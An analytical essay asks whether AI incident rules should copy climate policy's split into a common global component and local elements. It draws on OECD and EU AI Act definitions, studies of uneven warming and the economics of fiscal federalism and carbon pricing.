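# Global and local rules for AI incidents: does the climate-policy split fit?

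## What would it mean to split AI incident rules into a global and a local part?

Rules on AI incidents are the laws, standards and procedures that governments and companies use to prevent AI systems from causing harm and to respond when they do. Many AI systems operate in dozens of countries at once, but most laws apply within only one country.

In an invented case, a company in one country sells software that reads chest X-rays and ranks patients by how urgently they need a doctor. Hospitals in six countries use it. After a faulty update, the software starts to rate some collapsed lungs as routine. In two of the countries, patients die while they wait. In a third, radiologists look at every image within the hour whatever its rating, and they notice the error before it hurts anyone.

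The company's home country could set the rule that would have kept the faulty update out of hospitals, each of the six countries could set its own, or all of them could agree on one test. Warning hospitals, treating the patients and compensating the families looks like a more local job, because hospitals, courts and health ministries are mostly national. That intuition suggests splitting AI rules into a common component, which is the same everywhere, and local elements, which each country or industry sets for itself.

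Regulations are starting to require reporting of AI incidents, but there are no operational criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination as well as national handling, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

### Incidents, hazards and serious incidents

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions that its members can share. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The X-ray software and a chatbot both easily fit this definition.

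For the things that go wrong, Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, start from the difference between actual and potential harm. An **AI incident** is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. Four kinds of harm count:

- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health;
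- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

This wide definition covers deliberate misuse, malfunctions, and failures that arise only when two AI systems interact. Training a model can also fall under it, for example if the developer infringes copyright before anyone has used the product.

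An **AI hazard** is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, so the X-ray fault is an incident in the countries where patients died and a hazard in the country where radiologists caught it, although the software was identical. Other record-keepers set this boundary differently. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, includes both harms and near harms.

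A **serious AI incident** involves a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Many small incidents can add up to a serious one. An AI disaster, the most severe kind of incident, disrupts a community so badly that it may be unable to cope using its own resources.

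"Serious" has no numerical threshold, and Perset and Aranda write that "each jurisdiction may define it differently", so the shared vocabulary already leaves some choice to each jurisdiction. For example, a country that treats elections as critical infrastructure would classify AI-driven interference in them as disruption of infrastructure, while other countries would classify it as harm to communities. This choice can affect whether the interference counts as serious, because disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible to qualify and harm to a community does not.

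The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also defines a serious incident. Its definition, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, is close to the OECD's, but two differences could change how a case is classified. The EU list omits harm to communities, and it includes any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, whereas the OECD definition requires a serious breach.

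### Who is responsible, and where

The AI Act also defines the two standard terms for the parties involved. A **provider** develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and brings it to market or into service under its own name, for money or free. A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. In the X-ray case, the software company is the provider and the hospitals are deployers. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a cough is neither. EU lawmakers have since amended *Article 3*, but the wording of its definitions of provider, deployer and serious incident is unchanged.

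Supply chains can be longer than this. The software company may have built its product on another developer's general-purpose model, which makes it a "downstream provider" under the Act. A flaw in that model could then affect a hospital's software and a bank's at the same time. This is one reason proposals for common rules tend to focus on model developers.

A **jurisdiction** is a territory with its own power to make and enforce laws. One jurisdiction can be inside another. France has its own laws and is subject to EU law, and California is a jurisdiction inside the United States. "Local" can therefore mean a country in one discussion and a state in another. Some local elements are specific to an industry instead of a territory, such as a medical regulator's rules for hospitals. The provider, the deployer and the person harmed may also be in three different jurisdictions.

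Economists call it a **spillover** when one jurisdiction's action or inaction affects people in another. If the software company's home country lets it skip testing, patients abroad bear part of the risk. Spillovers can also be beneficial. If one strict health regulator forces the company to repair its software, hospitals in the other five countries get the repaired version too.

Spillovers are easy to confuse with problems that several countries merely have in common. The EU's legal category of "widespread infringement" covers both. It applies to a breach of EU law that harms people in at least two member states besides the one where the breach took place or where the responsible firm is established. It also applies when the same operator commits the same kind of breach in at least three member states at once. Harm that starts in one country and reaches another is a spillover. But a hospital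 chain that misuses the X-ray software in the same way in three countries may be causing three separate domestic problems, each of which a national regulator could stop without help.

A common rule can be a **floor** or a uniform rule. Suppose the six countries agree that a provider must test every update on 10,000 X-rays before release. If the rule is a floor, a country may demand 20,000 but may not accept 5,000. Cautious countries can be stricter, but the provider then has to meet several sets of requirements. If the rule is uniform, the number is 10,000 everywhere, and a provider that passes once can sell in all six countries. This is less work for the provider, but cautious countries must accept a level that they may think too low.

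Floors suit some subjects better than others. A testing requirement can clearly be made stricter or looser. A definition is harder to adjust without harm, because if one country widens "incident" to include near misses, its totals are no longer comparable with other countries' totals. A reporting form can combine a uniform standard with a floor. In the OECD's common reporting framework, seven of the 29 items are mandatory, and Perset and colleagues let other reporting systems make more of them mandatory.

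### Mitigation and adaptation in climate policy

The split considered here comes from research on climate change. In *Climate change heterogeneity*, the economists Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo (2025) measured how unevenly the world is warming and suggested that climate policies should contain "a common global component" and a local or regional one.

Climate policy has two main branches, mitigation and adaptation. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines both in its *Annex I Glossary*. **Mitigation** is human action to reduce greenhouse gas emissions or to enhance sinks, the processes that remove these gases from the atmosphere. Closing a coal plant and replanting a forest are both mitigation. **Adaptation** is adjustment to the actual or expected climate and its effects, to limit harm or make use of opportunities. Sea walls and emergency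 plans for heatwaves are adaptation, since they limit harm from warming but don't slow it.

It is natural to think of mitigation as the global part of climate policy and adaptation as the local part. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so emitting a tonne less of it helps everyone a little, wherever the cut takes place. Adaptation, such as building a sea wall, protects the people behind the wall.

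That pairing is only approximate, even for climate. In its Fifth Assessment Report, the IPCC referred to "global-scale mitigation" but expected near-term mitigation and adaptation to differ across sectors and regions. Even under a shared goal, one country may get most of its emissions cuts from power stations and another from farming. The effects of adaptation are not always local either. According to the IPCC glossary, adaptation can redistribute risk, lowering it for some people and raising it for others. For example, a flood barrier can push water towards a neighbouring country.

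### Carrying the distinction over to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) already applies half of this scheme to AI. It describes harm from AI as the end of a causal chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, a user does something risky with it, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. The paper calls measures that act on development or spread "capability-modifying" and likens them to climate mitigation. Adaptation measures act later in the chain and reduce the expected damage without changing which AI capabilities exist or how far they have spread.

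A measure is adaptation if it would still help with the AI system unchanged and just as many people having it.

The table sets out the chain. Its middle column follows Bernardi and colleagues' examples, mostly for spear phishing, in which a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick particular employees into granting access to their company's systems. The last column applies the same chain to the X-ray software.

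| Where the measure acts | Phishing emails | Faulty X-ray update |
|---|---|---|
| Development (mitigation) | Train the model to refuse harmful requests | Test the update and repair it before release |
| Diffusion (mitigation) | Cut off customers who break the terms of service | Release the update to a few hospitals first |
| Use (adaptation: avoidance) | Make staff contact details harder to find | Forbid hospitals to set waiting times by the rating alone |
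| Initial harm (adaptation: defence) | Train staff to recognise suspicious emails | Have a radiologist check images with a "routine" rating |
| Wider impact (adaptation: remedy) | Plant false documents among the real ones | Call patients back for treatment and compensate families |

Bernardi and colleagues doubt that restricting AI capabilities at the source, through rules for developers, will be enough. Training GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020; two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. As costs fall, more developers can build a given capability, so the rules have to cover more people. Users can also remove some safeguards cheaply, and even if some countries make safeguards compulsory, others will probably stay permissive. Restrictions at the source also affect legitimate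 users. A filter that stops a model from discussing virology may hinder a bioterrorist, but it also hinders students and disease researchers.

The split suggested by the warming research could be carried over to AI, with common international standards for model developers as the counterpart of mitigation and national and sectoral measures as the counterpart of adaptation. In the X-ray case, the six countries would agree on the tests that an update must pass, and each would decide how its hospitals may use the software and who compensates the families. Much of the international part does not yet exist in law. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most initiatives to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

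Applying the climate split to AI is a proposal that needs testing. Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo based their conclusion about climate policy on temperature data, which are not evidence about AI. Bernardi and colleagues sort measures by where they act in the causal chain, not by who should set them. Assigning mitigation to an international body and adaptation to national ones is an extra step, and some of their own examples fit it badly. They list international agreements against cyberterrorism as adaptation. Conversely, a single company can release its model in stages without any international standard. Bernardi and colleagues also point out that AI's role in causing harm is often far more indirect and unpredictable than the mechanisms behind climate change.

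Should AI incident rules have a common component with local elements? And are differences between countries' incidents a sound basis for deciding which rules should be common and which local?

The climate proposal began with measured differences between places, so it seems reasonable to look for similar differences in AI incidents. Exposure to AI does vary. Bengio and colleagues estimate that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, and probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But the record of AI harm is much less complete than the temperature record. The OECD's incident monitor relies on news reports, which the OECD acknowledges are likely to cover only a subset of incidents.

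The answers to the two questions could also differ. If all six countries in the X-ray case had suffered the same number of deaths, there would be no difference between them to measure, but they would still have a reason to agree on a common test, because all their hospitals run the same software.

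## What did the studies of uneven warming find, and what policy did they suggest?

Most studies of global warming follow the average temperature, but an average can hide large differences. CBS News' *41 U.S. states are getting warmer, each in its own way* retells a Spanish joke about statistics that Gonzalo used to make this point. One of two hungry people eats a whole chicken and the other starves, yet on average each has eaten half a chicken.

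Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo measured warming separately for cold, moderate and hot temperatures. They found that these rise at different rates, and that the pattern varies from place to place.

### From temperatures to quantiles

A **quantile** is the value below which a given share of observations lies. For Spain, the two economists used monthly temperatures from 30 weather stations, or 360 values a year. The 5% quantile of a year's values, written q05, is the temperature with 18 of the 360 values below it. The median, q50, has 180 below it, and q95 has 342.

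They did this for every year from 1950 to 2019, which gave a series of 70 values for each quantile. They could then look for a trend in each series, as one would in a series of averages.

For the globe, they used 2,192 stations, all on land, with 19,284 monthly values a year. The database lists 10,633 stations, but they kept only those with data for every year, because otherwise a change in the set of stations could look like a change in the climate. If a group of Arctic stations closed, for example, the data would lose its coldest readings and q05 would jump. For Spain, they kept 30 of 292 stations.

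In the worldwide data, quantiles correspond roughly to latitudes, and Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo treat q05 as the Arctic. Within Spain, much of the gap between q05 and q95 is the difference between winter and summer. So a faster rise at one end of the range can reflect a difference between regions in the worldwide data and between seasons in the Spanish data.

### Measuring and comparing the trends

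The basic tool is a straight line through the 70 yearly values of a quantile:

C(t) = α + β·t + u(t)

C(t) is the quantile's value in year t, α sets the level of the line, and u(t) is the amount by which that year lies above or below it. The coefficient that matters is β, the average change in °C per year. A quantile is warming if β is positive and statistically distinguishable from zero. The test allows for the fact that warm years tend to cluster. It can detect a trend but not whether the trend is straight or curved.

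A second test checks whether all the quantiles have the same slope. The results sort regions into four types:

- W0: no quantile has a trend, so there is no warming.
- W1: all quantiles rise at the same rate.
- W2: the low quantiles rise faster, so the gap between cold and hot temperatures shrinks.
- W3: the high quantiles rise faster, so the gap widens.

The type gives the shape of the warming but not its strength, for which Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo add two measures. To test for acceleration, they fit the line again to 1970–2019 alone and check whether it is steeper than the line for the whole period. To test for amplification, they replace time with the mean temperature:

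C(t) = α + β·mean(t) + ε(t)

Here β is how many degrees the quantile rises when the mean rises by 1°C, and ε(t) is the part of the quantile that the mean does not explain. A β above one means amplification. The mean can come from the region itself or from elsewhere, so the equation can relate Spain's hottest months to the global average.

The last step compares two regions, A and B, by fitting a line to the difference between them at each quantile:

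q(τ, t; A) − q(τ, t; B) = α(τ) + β(τ)·t + u(τ, t)

Here τ is the quantile (0.05 for q05, 0.95 for q95), and q(τ, t; A) is its value in region A in year t. The term α(τ) sets the level of the difference between the regions, β(τ) is the change in that difference per year, and u(τ, t) is again the yearly deviation from the line. If β(0.95) is positive, the hot end of A's range is warming faster than the hot end of B's. Region A **warming dominates** region B if β(τ) is at least zero at every quantile and above zero at one or more. If this condition holds only in one part of the range, the dominance is partial.

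### The globe and Spain

The table gives the trends that Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo published for 1950–2019, in °C per year. The last column is β(τ) from the dominance regression, with Spain as region A and the globe as region B. Apart from rounding, it equals the Spanish trend minus the global trend.

| Quantile | Globe | Spain | Spain minus globe |
|---|---|---|---|
| q05 (cold end) | 0.0404 | 0.0227 | −0.018 |
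| q50 (median) | 0.0179 | 0.0211 | 0.003 |
| q95 (hot end) | 0.0143 | 0.0335 | 0.019 |

Over 70 years, the global figures amount to a rise of about 2.8°C at the cold end and 1.0°C at the hot end. This pattern, with more warming at the cold end, is type W2. When the global mean rises by 1°C, the 5th percentile of temperature (q05) rises by 2.00°C and the 95th (q95) by 0.60°C. The q05 figure agrees with other research on the Arctic, which has mostly found that it warms about twice as fast as the world as a whole.

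In Spain, the upper end of the temperature distribution warmed most, by about 2.3°C from 1950 to 2019. The joint test for that period could not rule out that all Spanish quantiles shared one slope, so the country counts as W1, although q95 rose significantly faster than the median. The difference is clear for 1970–2019, when q95 rose by 0.0526°C a year and q05 by 0.0206°C, which makes Spain W3. Warming accelerated in both datasets, but more in Spain, where the trend in the mean is 0.0389°C a year since 1970, compared with 0.0242°C for the whole period.

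Spain only partly dominates the globe, because the cold end of its temperature distribution is warming more slowly. In a July 2022 preprint, Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo wrote that Spain dominated at every quantile except q05, but the published paper limits the claim to quantiles above the median. Both versions report the same coefficients, which support the narrower claim. The coefficients are negative at q10 and q20, and from q30 to the median they are positive but too small to distinguish from zero.

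The median result is the best argument for the method. Spain's hottest months were warming more than twice as fast as the hot end of the global range, but judged by medians or means alone, Spain was warming much like the rest of the world. A health ministry that used only those measures to plan for heatwaves would miss the faster warming in the hottest months.

Warming also differs within countries. Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo analysed daily temperatures from one station in Madrid and one in Barcelona, and found that Madrid is W3 and Barcelona, on the coast, is W1. These results give no obvious reason for the "local" part of a policy to be national. The two economists write that "how local we need to go" depends on how much warming varies at small scales.

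### The American states

In *Regional heterogeneity and warming dominance in the United States*, Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo (2026) applied the method to the contiguous states for 1950–2021, using more than 26,000 daily temperatures for each state. According to UC3M's *41 US states are warming, though each in a different way* (2026), a summary from Gonzalo's university, 27 states showed a significant rise in mean temperature, while 41 showed a rise in at least one part of the temperature range.

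The highest temperatures rose most on the West Coast, while the lowest temperatures rose most in Minnesota and the Dakotas, making winters there milder. Rhode Island, Arizona, Connecticut, Massachusetts and California top the ranking of states whose warming dominates that of other states.

The reported percentages do not quite fit the 48 states. UC3M gives 27 states as 55% and 41 as 84%, but out of 48 they would be 56% and 85%. Both published figures fit a total of 49. In the paper's abstract, however, the share of states without significant warming in the mean is 44%, which fits 21 of 48 but no whole number out of 49. SciTechDaily's *41 US States Are Getting Warmer, Just Not Where You'd Expect* (2026) lists eight states with no warming at any quantile, including Texas, Alabama and Illinois, which also brings the total to 49 when added to the 41.

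If the list of eight is right and there are 48 states, only 40 of them warmed somewhere in their range. The extra unit might be the District of Columbia or the country as a whole. Either way, the error is about one percentage point and doesn't change the main pattern.

The contrast between 27 and 41 also needs caution because testing many quantiles gives each state more chances to show a trend. Ten independent tests at the study's 5% level would produce at least one false trend about 40% of the time. The quantiles of one state's temperatures tend to move together, so the true risk is lower, but some of the additional states could still have been counted by chance. The share of states with no warming in the mean also changed, from 50% in a working paper with the same title (Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo, 2024) to 44% in the final version, while the 84% figure stayed the same.

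UC3M also reports that the states with the strongest warming dominance largely vote Democratic, while those with the least evident warming tend to vote Republican. This is only a correlation, and states such as Massachusetts and Mississippi differ in many other ways. But if people's experience of warming affects their support for climate policy, uneven warming could make a common policy harder to agree on, as well as making local policies more useful.

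### The policy proposal

In their 2025 paper, Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo conclude that mitigation and adaptation policies "should contain a common global component and a clear local-regional idiosyncratic element". In statistics, "idiosyncratic" means specific to one unit, here a region. They add that the local element is usually easier to put into practice, and that effective regional agreements are easier to reach than global ones. They offer no evidence about agreements to support either claim.

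Under the proposal, mitigation would have local elements and adaptation would have a common component. Because the proposal does not make mitigation global and adaptation local, it is not a model for combining common rules for AI developers with national rules for everyone else.

The idea also predates the comparison with Spain. *Existence of different types of Global Warming* summarises Gadea and Gonzalo's 2020 study of temperatures in Central England since 1772 and around the world since 1880. There, too, they found that lower temperatures rose faster than higher ones, and concluded that policy should have a common component and a regional element, although they mentioned only mitigation. The conclusion has changed little with the data. It depends on warming being somewhat uneven, but hardly at all on which places are warming faster or by how much.

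### What a common factor structure is

Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo describe the design they have in mind as "a type of common factor structure". In statistics, a **common factor structure** describes many series as one shared movement, which each series feels more or less strongly, plus a part peculiar to each. The simplest version is:

x(i, t) = λ(i)·f(t) + e(i, t)

Here x(i, t) is the value of series i at time t, for example the temperature in country i. The factor f(t) is shared by all countries, the loading λ(i) is how strongly country i responds to it, and e(i, t) is the local part.

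Suppose the shared factor rises by 0.02°C a year. Country A has a loading of one and no local trend, so it warms by 0.02°C a year. Country B warms by 0.04°C a year. If B has a loading of two and no local trend, stopping the shared factor's rise would stop the warming in both countries. If B instead has a loading of one and a local trend of 0.02°C a year, it would keep warming at half its old rate and would need its own remedy.

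The trends that Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo measured cannot distinguish these two cases, because they estimated neither a shared factor nor its loadings. Their amplification regression comes closest, using the global mean in place of f(t) and β in place of the loading. But a local trend that happens to move with the global mean would also raise β. They leave the causes of the different types of warming to future research, but note that other work suggests cloud cover as a possible cause of W2 and desertification as a possible cause of W3. If desertification explains part of Spain's pattern, part of the remedy may be for Spain to manage its land differently.

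*It's not the heat, it's the humidity!* (Casoli, Manera and colleagues, 2025) estimated a model of this kind for the climate, using up to 29 monthly climate variables for each of 37 European countries from 1950 to early 2024. It separated a factor shared by all the countries from factors specific to each one. The shared factor mostly followed temperature, while the national factors mostly reflected other weather and changes in water reserves. Both affected economic output, though the size of the estimated damage depended on how the researchers defined a country's normal climate. The structure therefore describes Europe's climate reasonably well, but that doesn't establish whether it is a good design for policy.

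Read literally as a policy design, the formula also allows several versions, and Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo do not choose between them. If the loadings differ, each country applies the common measure at its own strength, so one might have a full carbon price and another half of it. If every loading is one, the common component is the same everywhere. The local part of a factor model can also be negative, which would let a country fall below the common level unless the policy included a floor.

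### From measured differences to policy

The 2025 paper does not model policy. It has no emissions, costs of cutting them, estimates of damage or governments choosing between rules. Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo say that the mixed design would make policies more efficient, but to establish this they would have had to compare it with a uniform policy and with purely local ones. They mostly word their claims modestly, writing that the differences in warming "suggest" the design.

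The case for local adaptation is still fairly strong without a model. A region whose summers are getting hotter needs different preparations from one whose winters are getting milder, and UC3M quotes the researchers making this argument for farming, public health and infrastructure. But temperature is only a first guide, because two regions with the same trend at q95 can suffer very different harm if only one has air conditioning and a young population.

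The case for local mitigation is weaker. Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo write that Spain's position calls for stronger regional policies on both mitigation and adaptation. But carbon dioxide mixes worldwide, so cutting Spanish emissions does not cool Spain in particular. Countries may have good reasons, such as different costs, to cut emissions in different ways or by different amounts, but a map of temperature trends does not show those reasons.

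The measured differences also don't explain why part of the policy should be common to all regions. If every region warmed equally, the reason for joint action would remain, just as it would in the X-ray case if the death tolls were equal. If the regions' warming had nothing in common, there would be more local variation to measure but less reason for a shared policy. The common part of the proposal therefore needs an argument about shared causes and spillovers, and the temperature data can't provide one.

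For the economics, Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo cite three works by other researchers: one on climate policy when the poles warm faster, one on whether all countries should have the same carbon price, and one on the cost of emissions controls led by individual states.

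## When does a common rule combined with local ones beat either alone?

Economists decide which rules should be common and which local by comparing two kinds of loss. Jurisdictions that set their own rules are likely to ignore the harm they do to outsiders, while a single authority is likely to choose the same level for places with different needs. Combining common and local rules makes sense when harm to outsiders is the main problem for some decisions and a poor fit with local needs is the main problem for others.

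### A carbon price for two countries

Suppose the world has two countries, A and B. Each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in either one does $30 of damage in A and $70 in B. Each government can price emissions by taxing them or selling permits, and companies then make every cut that costs them less than the price.

If each government counts only the damage at home, A sets a price of $30 per tonne and B sets $70. A factory in A that could avoid a tonne for $50 will keep emitting it, although avoiding it would save the two countries a combined $100 in damage. The efficient price is $100 in both countries.

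One of the three works that Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo cite proves the general version. D'Autume, Schubert and Withagen (2016), in *Should the Carbon Price Be the Same in All Countries?*, consider a fuel that causes both global warming and local pollution such as soot. If governments can transfer money freely, the best tax on the fuel in country i is:

tax(i) = s(i) + [d(1) + d(2) + … + d(n)]

Here s(i) is the harm that soot from a unit of fuel does in country i, where the soot stays, and d(1) to d(n) are the climate damages that the same unit does in each of the n countries. The sum in brackets is the same for every country. If that sum is $100 for a tonne's worth of fuel, and the soot does $10 of harm in A and $25 in B, the taxes should be $110 in A and $125 in B.

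Like the policy proposal, this combines a common component with a local one, but here the local component comes from soot. The common sum does not show the difference between $30 and $70 in climate damage.

To put a value on cooperation, suppose also that in each country the first tonne costs almost nothing to avoid and each further tonne costs a dollar more than the one before. The table excludes the soot.

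| | Each country prices its own damage | Both set a price of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes avoided in A | 30 | 100 |
| Tonnes avoided in B | 70 | 100 |
| Damage avoided in both countries | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the cuts | $2,900 | $10,000 |
| Net gain for A | $2,550 | $1,000 |
| Net gain for B | $4,550 | $9,000 |
| Total net gain | $7,100 | $10,000 |

Acting separately wastes 29% of the possible gain. If the damage were $50 in each country, acting separately would still waste 25%, and the efficient price would still be $100. The reason for a common price is therefore the spillover, and uneven damage does not by itself justify uneven cuts in emissions.

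The table also shows why agreement is difficult. Country A gains $1,550 less under the common price than when both act alone. Country B gains $4,450 more, so it could compensate A and still be better off. But A would do better still, with a gain of $3,450, if B kept its price at $100 while A returned to $30.

In *The Evolving International Climate Change Regime*, Wiener and Felgenhauer (2024) give this temptation to free ride on other countries' cuts as one of two reasons for international cooperation. The other is leakage, which means that polluting industries may move to countries that don't restrict emissions. They add that a treaty binds only the countries that consent to it, so each country must expect to benefit from joining. In the example, B therefore has to pay A.

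### Where local decisions do better

A sea wall, by contrast, protects only the people behind it, so each town has good reason to choose the right height itself. Suppose one coastal town needs a wall five metres high and another needs one metre. If a national ministry orders three metres everywhere, the first town floods and the second pays for two metres of unnecessary concrete.

The economist Wallace Oates generalised this in 1972 as the **decentralisation theorem**, which concerns public goods, meaning goods whose benefits everyone in a place shares. If a public good benefits only the jurisdiction that provides it, and a central government could not provide it more cheaply, letting each jurisdiction choose its own efficient level is at least as good as setting any uniform level.

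*A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation* (Lipatov and Weichenrieder, 2016) summarises the theorem's conditions as no spillovers and no economies of scale. The theorem also compares local choice only with a uniform central rule, an assumption that *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) calls standard and useful but not entirely realistic. A ministry that could order five metres in one town and one metre in the other would do as well as the towns choosing for themselves. Finally, the theorem assumes that local governments pursue the welfare of their residents, which *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates, 2001) makes explicit.

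Most adaptation to climate change meets these conditions fairly well. A city's heat plan mainly helps people in that city, and city officials probably know better than an international body which residents live alone on the top floor.

Emissions do not meet them, and Oates explains why uneven effects make no difference to that. He distinguishes three ways in which pollution can determine environmental quality Q in place i:

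- Q(i) = f(E): quality depends on total emissions E, wherever they occur. Carbon dioxide and the gases that deplete the ozone layer work this way.
- Q(i) = g(e(i)): quality depends only on emissions in place i, as is roughly true of local drinking water.
- Q(i) = h(e(1), …, e(n)): quality depends on how much each place emits, as with acid rain.

Even when environmental quality depends on total emissions, it can differ greatly from place to place. Oates gives the expected regional effects of global warming as an example, and concludes that the problem needs a global solution because no single place controls total emissions.

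A uniform standard is usually wrong for acid rain too, because a power station upwind of a forest does more harm than one upwind of the sea. Oates considers this pattern the most common in practice. It is also the hardest to regulate, because the central authority needs a different tax or subsidy for each place.

Some economists would set common standards even for purely local pollution, because governments competing for factories may each relax their standards until all have dirtier air than their residents want (a "race to the bottom"). Oates and Robert Schwab showed that competition can instead lead to efficient standards if jurisdictions are small, do not act strategically and have a full range of taxes. A government that can tax only capital, which can leave, has a reason to set standards too low. Oates accepts that it is often realistic to drop the favourable assumptions, so a common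 floor can be worth having even when pollution does not cross borders.

### Measuring the two losses

Only measurement can show which loss is larger in a given case. *Heterogeneous Harm vs. Spatial Spillovers* (Banzhaf and Chupp, 2010) compares the two losses for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from American power stations, combining a simulation of the electricity industry with models of how the pollution spreads and what damage it does.

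A single national price on pollution would do better than letting each state count only the harm within its own borders, even though the benefits of cutting pollution differed between states by a factor of 5.7. The best possible policy would set a separate price in each state, counting harm in all of them, and would bring gains of $59.7 billion compared with no controls. The country would lose 0.2% of those gains with a single national price, and 31.5% if each state counted only its own harm.

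Part of the explanation is that so much of the pollution crosses state borders. The rest lies in the cost of cutting it. For each state, the loss from setting the wrong price is roughly:

loss = ½ × (error in the price)² × (extra cuts per extra dollar of price)

States acting alone set emissions prices too low, leaving many cheap cuts unmade, so a higher price would reduce emissions a lot. At the higher national price, companies have already made the cheap cuts, so a price that is somewhat wrong for a particular state changes its emissions very little.

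Banzhaf and Chupp assume that states ignore all harm to their neighbours. They cite evidence that large polluting plants tend to be in border counties, which fits the assumption. But they also cite a study that found no rise in total air emissions when the Reagan administration transferred responsibility to the states.

A country can have good reason to regulate power stations nationally but drinking water locally. Banzhaf and Chupp report a 1999 study by Dinan, Cropper and Portney, which found that a uniform national drinking water standard could cost some households up to $774 a year. Small water systems have to spend more per person to remove pollutants, and there is little or no spillover between areas to justify the expense.

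Besley and Coate reached a similar conclusion in a general model, which Agrawal and colleagues summarise. Local provision is better when spillovers are weak, because the gain from fitting local preferences exceeds the loss from ignoring neighbours, and central provision is better when spillovers are strong.

Economists generally expect spillovers to cause inefficiency, but they have found exceptions. *Think Locally, Act Locally* (Ogawa and Wildasin, 2009) showed that governments acting alone can sometimes reach an efficient result even when emissions cross borders. In its model, competition for mobile capital pushes each government to tax it too lightly, while the harm from pollution gives each a reason to tax it more heavily, and the two effects can cancel out. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) describes conditions under which larger spillovers narrow the gap between central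 and local provision. Agrawal and colleagues treat Ogawa and Wildasin's result as an exception to the general view, and the results for air pollution suggest that the general view is the better starting point.

### Should poorer countries have a lower carbon price?

The strongest argument for unequal carbon prices is that countries have unequal incomes. In 1994 Graciela Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal argued that a uniform price is right only if rich countries can compensate poor ones. If they cannot, a dollar spent on cutting emissions is a larger sacrifice in a poor country, so poor countries should do less.

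D'Autume and colleagues tested this argument under more realistic assumptions. Governments in their model have to pay for public services with taxes that distort people's choices, so they may tax fuel partly to raise revenue. The case for a uniform carbon price still held, although they had expected that these taxes might undermine it, since a distortion in one place can make the usual rules wrong elsewhere. As long as money can move between countries, an international agency can set one carbon price and each government can add its own taxes for soot and revenue.

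Existing differences in fuel tax are therefore no argument against a common carbon price, provided governments have set those taxes sensibly. In 2012, taxes on petrol were 13% of the pump price in the United States and 39% in Germany.

The result changes if each country gets back exactly the carbon revenue that its own people paid and there are no other transfers. Leaving out soot and the cost of raising revenue, the best prices then satisfy:

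w(i) × price(i) = w(1)·d(1) + w(2)·d(2) + … + w(n)·d(n)

Here w(i) is the weight a planner gives to an extra dollar in country i, and it is higher in poorer countries. The right-hand side is the same for every country, so a country with twice the weight gets half the price.

For the two countries above, the formula can set a lower price in the country with more than twice the climate damage. Suppose A is poorer and an extra dollar counts twice as much there. The right-hand side is 2 × 30 + 70 = 130, so the price should be $65 in A and $130 in B. If B is the poorer one instead, the right-hand side is 30 + 2 × 70 = 170, so the price should be $170 in A and $85 in B, where the damage is greater.

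These unequal prices depend on income, and they still need international agreement. A country acting alone would charge only for the damage it suffers itself, and in all four cases the price is higher than that.

D'Autume and colleagues are cautious about redistributing income through carbon prices. They think the gains may be small, and that redistributing a substantial amount this way would be very inefficient. They also point out that transfers between countries already exist. Governments agreed in Cancún in 2010 to set up the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries pay for their climate policies. Citizens may object to large transfers between countries, but these don't require the kind of information that governments lack to set a separate tax for each individual.

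### How far the cited works support the proposal

D'Autume and colleagues support the form of policy that Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo propose, with local elements for soot, revenue and sometimes poverty. Gadea Rivas and Gonzalo also cite two other works, which support different parts of the proposal.

Brock and Xepapadeas (2017), in *Climate change policy under polar amplification*, address uneven warming most directly. They divide the Northern Hemisphere into two regions at 30 degrees north. Heat and moisture move from the southern region to the northern one, which therefore warms more. Warming in the north can also harm the south, for example by melting ice, which raises sea levels. Brock and Xepapadeas then ask how wrong the carbon tax would be if a regulator ignored this movement of heat.

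The regulator sets the tax too low if an extra degree of warming in the north does more total harm than an extra degree in the south, and too high if it does less. In the paper's main example, an extra degree in the north is four times as harmful, and the correct tax is 12.3% higher than the regulator's. Across the simulations, the error in the tax ranged from 6% to 20% and cost the equivalent of 0.15% to 2% of consumption. The paper describes these as ballpark estimates from a highly simplified model.

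The corrected tax is still one tax for both regions. Uneven warming affects its level by changing the total damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Brock and Xepapadeas leave differences in tax between rich and poor regions to future research. In another working paper, *Spatial Heat Transport, Polar Amplification and Climate Change Policy* (2016), they found that poorer latitudes should pay less per unit of emissions, so income is again a reason for taxes to differ.

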